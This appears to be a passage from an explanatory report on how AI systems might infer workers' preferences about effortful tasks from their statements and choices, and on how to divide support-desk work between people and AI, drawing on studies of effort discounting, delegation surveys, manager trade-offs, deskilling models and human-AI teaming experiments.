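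A rating can also seem to disagree with choices because researchers have measured the wrong thing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people. The participants first rated the importance of seven qualities of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. When the researchers measured these qualities with formulas applied to the text, people's priorities did not match their scores. When they instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that others considered strong on it.

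On the support desk, a system might measure how challenging a ticket is by the length of the account history. A worker who says they like challenging tickets but avoids those with long histories may find long histories tedious rather than challenging.

Specific statements were more informative than general ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight when they scored answers. Their priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this.

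Importance ratings also don't require any trade-offs. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated helpfulness 90 on average, factuality 89 and fluency 87, and 33 people rated all seven qualities the same. A worker can likewise rate both good pay and easy work as very important, but those ratings don't show how much pay they would give up for easier work, which is what k measures.

### Do people who say they enjoy thinking choose to think?

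People who take the Need for Cognition questionnaire rate how well statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. If choices between tasks reveal a general attitude to effort, people with high scores should be more willing to choose demanding tasks, and different ways of measuring that willingness should agree.

*Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (Mækelæ and colleagues) reports six studies, with 663 people in total, that compared effort discounting, the demand selection task and a set of reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Not everyone did every task, but each comparison included at least 402 people.

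| Measure | Correlation with Need for Cognition | Correlation when the same people repeated the task |
|---|---|---|
| Value placed on harder memory tasks | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Score on reasoning problems | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Choosing the more demanding option in the demand selection task | 0.09, not statistically significant | 0.54 |

The three measures were nearly unrelated to one another, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.07. Even the statistically reliable links with the questionnaire were weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 means that someone who scores above the median on the questionnaire has a 55% chance of scoring above the median on the other measure, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

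The tasks differ in ways that may explain this. In effort discounting, people know the demand and pay of each option, while in the demand selection task they have to discover which option is easier. The people who did best on the reasoning problems tended to find them less effortful, so a high score may reflect ability rather than willingness to work hard. If an AI system estimates how much someone dislikes effort from one kind of choice, the estimate therefore may not apply to another kind.

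In *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*, Strobel, Wieder and colleagues (2020) had 217 participants do two versions of the demand selection task, one with numbers and one with letters, and repeat both about five weeks later. Each time, participants also filled in four questionnaires on enjoying thinking and on self-control. A statistical model separated the stable differences between people from the effects of the day, the particular measure and random error.

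Stable differences between people accounted for 59% of the variation in how much they avoided demand and 54% of the variation in their questionnaire scores. But after the researchers controlled for mental speed and related abilities, the stable parts of the two measures were unrelated (a correlation of −0.06). So people can choose consistently in ways that have little to do with how they consistently describe themselves.

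An earlier experiment with 50 students had found a correlation of 0.38 between self-control and willingness to choose the demanding option. Strobel and colleagues' sample was large enough that they would probably have detected a correlation half that size. They suggest that the task creates what psychologists call a strong situation, which pushes nearly everyone towards the same behaviour, so personality has little effect. Working at a support desk ten minutes before closing time may have the same effect.

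Three studies of effort discounting found different correlations between Need for Cognition and the value people place on effortful work, but all three could be measuring the same weak link. *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later* (Johnson and Most, 2022) found a correlation of 0.31 in 72 people, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.51. *Domain-general cognitive motivation* (Crawford, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of only 0.08 in 104 people, which is compatible with one from −0.08 to 0.23. Mækelæ and colleagues' 0.17 falls within both ranges. Zerna and colleagues' mixed results for people who prefer harder levels are also consistent with a weak link.

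Crawford and colleagues found better agreement between two sets of choices. Participants who gave up more money to avoid a memory task also tended to give up more to avoid having to understand speech through background noise (a correlation of 0.29). The correlation rose to 0.34 after the researchers controlled for performance, memory capacity and a questionnaire measure of sensitivity to rewards. Some of the agreement may come from using the same pricing procedure for both tasks, but it still suggests that people's dislike of effort is partly general.

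Both tasks paid the same at first, so participants could show a preference for the harder one. Five almost always chose it, and Crawford and colleagues repeated the analysis without them in case they had ignored the instructions. The precaution was sensible and made little difference here, but a system that routinely discarded such people would lose the evidence that some people enjoy effort.

Alternatively, questionnaires may predict how hard people work on a task better than they predict whether people choose it. Kührt, Pannasch and colleagues (2021), in *Dispositional individual differences in cognitive effort investment*, combined questionnaires on enjoying thought and on self-control into one score. Kührt, Graupner and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive effort investment*, then measured speed, accuracy, brain activity and pupil size while 148 people did assigned tasks. The score was directly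 related only to accuracy on a memory task. On some other measures, people with different scores responded differently to changes in pay or demand, so the predictions were partly right.

### How unreliable measures hide agreement

Two measures of the same thing can correlate weakly because each contains random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation between people that is not random error. Researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice and calculating the correlation between the results. The observed correlation between two measures is then

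observed correlation = true correlation · √(reliability of one · reliability of the other).

Suppose the true correlation between workers' dislike of effort and their questionnaire scores is 0.5, the estimates from the log have a reliability of 0.5, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. We would observe a correlation of 0.5 · √(0.5 · 0.8), or about 0.32, and might underestimate how closely the two are related.

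This could matter for the demand selection task, which had a reliability of 0.54 in Mækelæ and colleagues' test. The Need for Cognition questionnaire had a reliability of 0.83 in Strobel and colleagues' study. With these reliabilities, the task and the questionnaire would correlate at only about 0.67 even if they measured exactly the same trait.

But the correlations remain weak after correcting for unreliability. The correlation between Need for Cognition and demanding choices rises from 0.09 to 0.13, and the one for effort discounting rises from 0.17 to 0.21. Strobel and colleagues applied the same correction to their own data and found a correlation of only −0.10 between the questionnaire trait and avoiding demand. The correction is uncertain because Mækelæ and colleagues estimated reliability from about 40 people for demand selection and about 27 for effort discounting. But even if demand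 selection had a reliability of only 0.3, the corrected correlation would be 0.17.

An AI system could estimate the reliability of its own inferences by calculating each worker's k separately from odd and even days and correlating the two across workers. If the correlation is low, the system needs more choices per worker before it can usefully compare its estimates with a questionnaire. The correlation can be high even when the estimates are wrong, because a system that mistakes a dislike of slow tickets for a dislike of effort would do so on both odd and even days. The formula would not correct this mistake, because it corrects only for random error.

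### How words and choices can differ without either being false

Trait questionnaires measure how people differ from one another, while a choice shows which of two tickets someone prefers. Suppose one worker takes disputes 30% of the time and everyone else on the team takes them 10% of the time. This worker could truthfully say they like challenging work more than their colleagues do, but they still prefer resets most of the time. A general statement also covers many situations that a week's log doesn't include, such as projects outside the support desk.

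Crawford and colleagues point out that people may also describe themselves in a flattering way or remember their past choices selectively. Few workers would tell an AI system installed by their employer that they prefer easy work. Workers may believe their own flattering descriptions, so even a sincere statement can be a poor predictor of their next choice.

Timing matters too. Johnson and Most had students practise typing words backwards, then used effort discounting to find how much money for no typing they valued the same as $20 for typing more words. The typing and the pay would both come immediately, in a day or in a month.

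| | Now | In a day | In a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | $15.39 | $15.86 | $16.04 |
| 100 words | $7.63 | $9.04 | $10.17 |
| All lengths, lowest third on Need for Cognition | $8.45 | $10.06 | $11.17 |
| All lengths, highest third on Need for Cognition | $12.64 | $13.44 | $13.03 |

Typing 100 words seemed less unpleasant when it was a month away, and students who said they did not enjoy thinking accounted for most of the change. Their values differed from those of students who said they enjoyed thinking by more than $4 when the work was immediate, but by less than $2 when it was a month away, and the smaller difference could be due to chance.

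Everyone answered the questions about now first and those about next month last, so some of the change could come from getting used to the questions. Typing more words also takes longer. Still, Johnson and Most cite an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues with a similar result. People who had to divide effortful tasks between two weeks assigned more of them to the earlier week when both weeks were further off.

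A worker who says they would happily take a dispute next week may mean it and still refuse one today. To check the statement fairly, we should compare it with choices the worker makes a week in advance.

### Predicting choices the system has not seen

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI system predicts people better from their words or from their choices. Their 267 participants first made 13 choices between lotteries, such as between a certain payment and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose for them, and finally made 13 new choices, which the AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, had to predict.

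| What the AI system knew about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| An AI-written description based on those choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as the choices came from the less obvious problems. The AI-written descriptions did nearly as well as the choices, so words can convey these preferences, but most people did not find the right words. Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and there was no difference for the rest.

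The AI system was right 65% of the time with no information about the individual, so most of the accuracy came from knowing what people in general prefer. Other studies show even smaller gains from personal information. In Chen and colleagues' data on AI answers, personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of people in general. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate individual weights well.

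For the emails, Lai and colleagues correctly predicted 61.3% of choices with weights based on behaviour, 57.7% with weights based on participants' rankings, and 58.9% with equal weights for all four features. Weights based on rankings were therefore slightly less accurate than equal weights, but none of the methods was very accurate.

This kind of check favours choices over statements because it tests both against further choices. If we instead asked people a month later which tickets they were glad to have taken, their earlier statements might predict the answers better. Ellis and Huang's lotteries also took no effort to carry out, so their results don't show which method would better predict who takes a dispute.

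### Showing people the estimate

It is easy to show a worker the estimate and ask whether it is right, but the answer is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people explained choices they had not made, so a worker might also find reasons to agree with a wrong estimate.

Ellis and Huang's experiment provides indirect evidence. Participants decided whether an AI system should use their written instructions or their past choices to choose for them. Among people for whom one method worked better, 56% picked that method, which is not reliably better than chance. They did try to pick well, since 82% chose the method they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. They might have found it easier to assess a description of their own preferences, but they weren't shown one.

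A stricter test would show each worker two unlabelled descriptions, their own and a colleague's, and ask which fits them better. With 40 workers, at least 26 would have to pick their own for the result to be unlikely by chance (a probability below 5%). The two descriptions would have to differ on the preference being tested, because workers could otherwise recognise themselves by something irrelevant, such as their working hours.

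A worker who accepts a description of their preferences has not agreed to what the system might do with it. They might agree that they usually choose resets, for example, and still object to being given nothing else.

### What workers want automated and what they use AI for

Surveys of workers provide stated preferences on a much larger scale. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations to rate how much they would want an AI system to do their tasks if it could do them completely. The average rating was above the middle of the scale for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Workers open to automating a task most often said that automation would free up time for more valuable work.

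Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28), which suggests that people want to keep some work for its own sake. But the survey had them think about enjoyment and job loss just before giving their ratings, which may have strengthened the correlation.

Shao and colleagues compared these wishes with records of what people used Claude.ai for in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. This doesn't show that the workers misreported their wishes, because the survey and the records cover different people. An occupation with few workers would also contribute little to the total even if all of them used AI every day. Some employers may have banned AI, and the survey question assumed that AI could do each task completely, which a chatbot of that time could not do for many of them. The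 comparison is still a good reason not to treat usage records as a list of what workers want.

*Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026) avoids the first problem by comparing how much students wanted to use AI with how much those same students used it. It covers 12 academic tasks done by online graduate students in computer science. They generally used AI less than they wanted to, with some of the largest gaps for planning their studies, making flash cards and finding resources. Concerns about correctness and academic norms may have held them back on some tasks. But the students reported their own use, so the study compares one kind of statement with another.

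What people say about delegation depends on their beliefs as well as their tastes, just as their choices do. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI one point more wanted about half a point more automation on a five-point scale, after the researchers accounted for the type of task and other factors. The chess players' stated roles depended on how strong they imagined their partner to be. Shao and colleagues also warn that workers may withhold honest answers because they fear surveillance or losing their jobs.

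### A colleague who says one thing and does another

Suppose Cleo says she likes challenging tickets, but chooses eight resets and two disputes when both pay the same. If we start by treating the three values of k as equally likely and set beta to 1, her choices alone give a probability of 0.86 that she dislikes effort.

We can treat her statement as evidence in the same way. Suppose 90% of people who enjoy effort would say they like challenging tickets, and 60% of those who are indifferent and 40% of those who dislike effort would also say so because it sounds good. The probability that Cleo dislikes effort then falls only to 0.80, because her ten choices are stronger evidence than her one statement.

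This changes if Cleo's choices could have another cause. Suppose her manager may be counting closed tickets, which would add 2 units to the utility of a reset. A reset is then better for her by 1 unit if she enjoys effort and the manager is counting (2 − 1 = 1), and also if she dislikes effort and nobody is counting. Observing more of these choices can't distinguish the two explanations. If they start out equally likely, her statement raises the probability that she enjoys effort to 0.69.

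One reason to trust Cleo's choices over her words is that she gives up nothing by saying what she likes, but each time she avoids a dispute, she gives up a chance to do what she says she likes. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, choices also predicted new choices slightly better than words did. But the manager's count shows that a choice can reflect the terms of the work rather than a liking for it. Different choices can also suggest different preferences, as in Mækelæ and colleagues' study, where three measures were unrelated to one another.

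One reason to trust Cleo's words is that she knows about the count, her workload and her plans, none of which appear in the log. She may also want to become someone who takes disputes, and her past choices can't show that. But people often don't know what influences them and explain their choices with plausible theories. This objection is strongest against general self-descriptions. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants who asked for shorter answers tended to score answers accordingly, so a specific request from Cleo would deserve more trust than a general statement such as "I like a challenge".

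People probably have some settled preferences about effort before anyone asks about them. Their effort discounting was similar when they repeated the task, and more than half of the variation in demand avoidance was stable over five weeks. A sceptic might still trust neither stated nor inferred preferences, because people often construct a preference when asked for one. On this view, Cleo had no settled attitude to disputes until a question or a ticket prompted one. That probably goes too far, but the stable preference may be narrower than a liking for challenge, such as a dislike of switching between rules.

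Current AI systems differ in how they resolve such conflicts. Ellis and Huang gave AI systems both a person's instructions and that person's choices. When the two led to different predictions, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. One assistant could therefore give Cleo's words more weight than another would, even if nobody on the support desk had decided that it should.

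An assistant could instead ask her about the possible explanations.

| Question | What the answer could clarify |
|---|---|
| Which recent tickets would you call challenging? | Whether she was thinking of disputes at all |
| How long would this dispute take you, and how likely are you to solve it? | Whether she avoids disputes because she expects them to be slow or to go badly |
| Would you still take the reset if nobody counted closed tickets? | Whether the count explains her choices |
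| Should I keep a dispute for you on Thursday morning? | Whether she wants demanding work when she can plan for it |
| Would you miss disputes if I took them all? | Whether she values having some of them |

The assistant should ask these questions before showing Cleo its estimate, so that she doesn't just agree with it. Her answers are also behaviour, so by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument the assistant can't determine what she wants from them without assumptions about how she answers. But they can help it find more informative choices to offer her. For example, it could keep a dispute for Thursday, have the manager give the dispute the same credit as the resets it replaces, and see what Cleo does.

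If she takes the dispute and asks for another, her statement was a better guide to her preferences than her log. If she asks for the dispute on Monday but hands it back on Thursday, she is like the procrastinating worker, and someone still has to decide whether the assistant should help her keep to her plan.

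## Dividing the work according to inferred preferences

Even a correct estimate of what a worker likes doesn't determine who should do which ticket. An AI system could give the worker tickets they like, spare them tickets they dislike, or ignore the estimate and try to get as many tickets solved as possible.

Suppose Dana likes disputes and dislikes fraud alerts. She solves 70% of disputes, and the AI system solves 90%. She solves 95% of fraud alerts, and the AI system solves 80%. One ticket of each kind arrives. If an aim for dividing the work doesn't determine who handles a ticket, it goes to whoever is more likely to solve it.

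| Aim | Dispute | Fraud alert | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve as many as possible | AI | Dana | 1.85 |
| Spare Dana what she dislikes | AI | AI | 1.70 |
| Give Dana what she likes | Dana | Dana | 1.65 |
| Do both for Dana | Dana | AI | 1.50 |

Respecting both of Dana's preferences costs 0.35 solved tickets out of 1.85. Her log can't tell us whether that is worth it.

### How much accuracy managers give up

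*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) examines how people decide on behalf of someone else which work to give to AI. In the study, 800 people played a manager who assigns projects to an employee or an AI system. For each project, participants saw how much more or less accurate the employee would be than the AI system. They also saw how much more or less the employee would enjoy the project than their usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100.

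The researchers fitted a logistic model to the choices:

P(employee) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = b₀ + b_acc · (x_employee − x_AI) + b_enj · e.

Here x is expected accuracy from 0 to 100, e is the employee's expected enjoyment, and b₀ is any general leaning towards people or AI. The formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options. Dividing b_acc by b_enj gives the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy.

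Among the 200 participants who knew nothing about a project's importance, the exchange rate was 3.46. The other 600 also saw whether the stakes were low, medium or high for the organisation. We can apply the participants' exchange rates to Dana's dispute by treating success rates as accuracy, which makes the AI system 20 points more accurate. We also assume she would enjoy the dispute 70 points more than her usual task. The last column sets b₀ to zero.

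| Stakes | Exchange rate | Enjoyment needed to offset 20 points of accuracy | Chance that a manager gives Dana the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 59 | 57% |
| Medium | 4.03 | 81 | 43% |
| High | 6.11 | 122 | 28% |

At high stakes, Dana would have to enjoy the dispute more than the scale allows before the odds turned in her favour.

Participants also gave more weight to dislike than to enjoyment. When the stakes were unspecified, one point of accuracy was worth 3.01 points of dislike but 4.05 points of enjoyment. Participants were more willing to give up accuracy to spare an employee an unpleasant project than to give them a pleasant one. This difference also appeared at medium and high stakes, but not reliably at low stakes.

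These figures measure what people playing managers valued for a hypothetical employee, not what employees want. Dana might care more than her manager does about getting customers their money back, and prefer to leave disputes to the AI system. Collins and colleagues also told participants that each project would involve a different, randomly selected employee, so nobody had to consider whether Dana might get bored, improve or quit. Because participants saw so few facts about each project, they may have assumed that enjoyment was supposed to count.

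The participants were told how much the employee would enjoy each project. An AI system on a real support desk would have to infer this from a log, and its estimate would not be in enjoyment points. Effort discounting could show how much pay Dana would give up to handle a dispute, but somebody would still have to decide how many unsolved tickets that preference is worth.

### Language models as managers

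Collins and colleagues put the same decisions to 21 language models, 40 times each. When the stakes were unspecified, 13 of the models had exchange rates that differed reliably from people's. In eight of those, it took more enjoyment to offset a point of accuracy than it did for people, and in five it took less. Six models gave more weight to liking than to dislike, whereas people gave more weight to dislike.

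Most models also reacted more strongly to the stakes than people did. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes 19 gave it less. From low to high stakes, the exchange rate rose by a median of 18.1 for the models, compared with 3.2 for people. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, always chose the more accurate worker at high stakes when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

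A firm that lets a language model divide the queue therefore adopts that model's exchange rate, which could change when the firm switches models or labels more tickets as important. The firm could instead set its own rate and test whether the model follows it.

### People rarely chose the partner that scored the most

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, provide evidence that people do not always want an AI system to take as much work as it can do well. They had 287 people play a game with an AI partner, catching moving targets worth different numbers of points. The person clicks on a target, and their square moves to intercept it. Whoever reaches the target first gets the points, which also count towards a team score.

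Each participant played with two of five AI partners and chose the one they preferred. They did this once with up to five targets on the screen and once with up to 15. Four of the partners treated the participant's latest click as a sign of what the participant was about to catch.

| Partner | How it selects targets | Chosen with up to 5 targets | Chosen with up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Follows the plan worth the most points, whatever the participant has clicked | 20% | 23% |
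| Omit | Does the same, but leaves the clicked target and any others on the participant's path | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Works like Omit, but stays in the half of the area away from the participant | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Works like Omit, but pauses between targets for about as long as the participant does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Works like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

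The Ignorant partner scored the most points itself, and participants scored the fewest when they played with it. With few targets, the Ignorant partner also produced the highest team score, closely followed by Omit. With many targets, Omit's team score was slightly higher than Ignorant's, but the difference could be due to chance.

The gap between the participant's score and the partner's reliably predicted which partner people chose, while neither score alone did. People preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, and they minded scoring lower than their partner more than scoring higher. When targets were scarce, people also avoided partners that caught targets the person had already clicked.

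Participants seem to have wanted a capable partner that left them the targets they had picked. The Ignorant partner wasn't popular, which suggests that they didn't want the AI to do as much as possible. But they didn't want it to do as little as possible either. With few targets, participants scored highest alongside the Delay partner, yet 77% of those who compared it with Omit preferred Omit.

People may want to do more of the work themselves in a game than in a queue of password resets, and Mayer and colleagues paid everyone the same $5, so a low score didn't reduce anyone's pay. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did pay for performance. Its 241 participants played the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI partners and earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. Even so, the correlation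 between the team's score and participants' ratings of their partner's teamwork was only 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when a partner that played at random was excluded. However, Hanabi players take turns, so the AI partners could not take over the work.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 US adults to state how much of an everyday task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers and "none" in 16%, and most answers fell in between. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted AI to do less, although trust in the AI made a much larger difference. A worker who hands over many disputes may therefore still want to keep some.

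### How the division of work changes later choices

An AI system that acts on its estimate also affects the evidence it will receive. In the first ticket example, three resets in a row raised the probability that the worker dislikes effort to 0.73. If the system then takes every dispute, further resets provide no evidence about the worker's preference, so the system can't find out whether the worker is in fact someone who doesn't dislike effort, which still has a probability of 0.27.

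The worker may also change. Suppose someone who is indifferent to effort solves 90% of both kinds of ticket, but avoids disputes for two weeks after a customer shouts at them. The AI system takes over the disputes. A year later, the worker is out of practice, would solve only 50% of them and avoids them for the same reason as Ben. The system's predictions are now right, so checking them against new choices would not reveal that it was wrong about the worker a year earlier.

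*AI as Teammate* (2026) calls this kind of loss deskilling and points out that each decision to delegate may be reasonable by itself. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe the process with two equations:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δ · p · θ]

dp/dt = κ · p(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_AI)²]

The person's skill θ and the AI system's skill θ_AI range from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks the person hands over. In the first equation, the person's skill grows with the tasks they do and fades with those they hand over, and Δ sets how fast it fades. In the second, the person hands over more tasks whenever the AI system does better work, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

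In the long run, nearly everyone in this model either becomes fully skilled and hands over nothing, or loses their skill and hands over everything. Suppose that the person and the AI system both have a skill of 0.5 and that Δ is 2. The dividing line between the two outcomes is then at one third of tasks handed over. Someone who hands over 20% improves, overtakes the AI system and hands over less, while someone who hands over 50% gets worse, falls behind and hands over more. If the AI system's skill were 0.8, the dividing line for the same person would be at 11% or lower, so a better AI system makes it easier to lose the skill.

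Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to real people, and the people in it delegate because the AI system performs better, not because they dislike the work. But an AI system that takes on tasks a person dislikes also raises p, so it could push that person past the threshold. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for deciding which tasks to give to AI, suggests a less permanent outcome, in which a person whose skill has faded may return to the task with AI assistance, relearn it and then delegate it again.

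Losing a skill may not matter if the worker never needs it again, but it matters more if the AI system sometimes fails or the worker wants a job that involves disputes. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) notes that as AI becomes more reliable, people need their skills less often but get fewer chances to practise them.

### Offering, assigning and asking

The simplest way to keep learning about a preference is to offer the worker a dispute now and then. If the worker in the first example accepts one dispute when a reset is also available, the probability that they dislike effort falls from 0.73 to 0.58. If they accept a second, it falls to 0.40, and indifference becomes the most likely explanation.

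Each time Dana takes a dispute, the expected number of solved tickets falls by 0.2, so giving her ten out of every hundred disputes would reduce it by two. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends accepting such minor inefficiencies to maintain people's skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* treats them as an investment that reduces output now but raises the worker's skill and earning capacity later. A firm that expects Dana to leave has less reason to make that investment.

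Offering a worker a few disputes may reveal whether they like handling them, but may not preserve their skill. If the AI system always takes 90% of the disputes, Huang and Vishnoi's first equation implies that the worker's skill will settle at 0.05 when Δ is 2, and at 0.53 when Δ is 0.1. We don't know how quickly people forget how to handle billing disputes, so we can't say how many they need to stay in practice. Workers can also decline the disputes they are offered. Assigning disputes guarantees practice and shows how many the worker can still solve, but it doesn't show whether the worker likes them. To measure both skill and preference, a system would have to assign some disputes and offer others.

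Asking the worker doesn't reduce the number of tickets solved, but it interrupts them, and their answer may conflict with their choices. The system could also ask when it first takes over a kind of ticket, and again after a few months in case the reason for taking it over no longer applies.

The AI system can also draw up a shortlist and let the worker choose from it. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this can help even if the system's preferences differ from the person's. In the paper's example, Alice picks her best route 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second-best. A map service that ranks the routes differently offers her only her best and third-best routes, which removes the one she tends to choose by mistake, so she always picks the best. The shortlist would harm her if it left out her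 best route. Similarly, a worker who had started to like handling disputes could not show it if the shortlist left disputes out.

### Letting people adjust the division

People can also correct the AI system themselves. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) tested this with 116 people in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Before each round with an adjustable AI partner, participants could encourage or discourage two of its actions, putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes. They also played with a partner whose settings they could see but not change, and with one whose settings were hidden.

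Participants most often chose the adjustable partner for a final round. At equal scores, they also rated it as more effective and more enjoyable than the partner with fixed, visible settings. The increase in enjoyment was about as large as that from delivering 1.3 more dishes.

When participants controlled the AI, they often chose settings that did not produce the highest score, even though they earned a bonus for every dish. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one activity and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that participants wanted a predictable partner. Some may instead have had a contribution preference, since discouraging the AI from delivering dishes leaves more deliveries for the person. Others may not have played enough rounds to find out which settings worked best.

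Participants were also more critical of a partner that strayed from its settings if they had chosen those settings themselves. An override that the system only sometimes follows could therefore be especially frustrating. The override should also be available throughout the day. As Nargund and colleagues point out, the parts of a task that people want to do may change as the task goes on, along with their trust in the AI, the complexity of the decisions and how much control they want.

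On the support desk, an override would let a worker take back a dispute that the AI system had claimed. Using it would give the system new evidence about a kind of ticket it had stopped offering. Never using it would be much weaker evidence, because the worker may be happy with the arrangement, may have forgotten that they can change it, or may worry that their manager will see them closing tickets more slowly.
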